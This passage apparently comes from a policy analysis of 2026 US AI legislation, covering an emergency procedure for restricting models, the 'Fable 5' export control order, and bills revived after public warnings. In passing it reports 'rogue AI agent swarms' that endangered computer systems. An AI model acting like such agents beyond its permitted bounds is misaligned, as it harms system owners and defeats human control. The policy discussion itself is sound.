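The earlier export control order against Fable 5 may better explain the bill's emergency procedure. Under the bill, that procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get a hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to show that the evidence is adequate. LawAI had complained that officials were using powers not designed for advanced AI, without due process for the company, and the Fable 5 order was open to the same criticism. The doubtful order thus strengthened the case for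 a proper law, which even companies could support as protection against arbitrary restrictions.

In September the pressure came mainly from people speaking out. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction, and Amodei called for a slowdown days later. Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life into existing bipartisan proposals". Gottheimer and Lawler announced their bill for NSA reviews that month, and Gottheimer said the warning signs were "flashing red".

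Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. When they introduced it in September 2025, years of work on evaluations supported it, but there had been no recent emergency, and it sat in committee for a year. In September 2026 they asked for a vote on the same text, telling congressional leaders in a letter that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger to computer systems. The incidents gave them a better argument for the testing they had already proposed, but House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and the House left for its election recess without acting.
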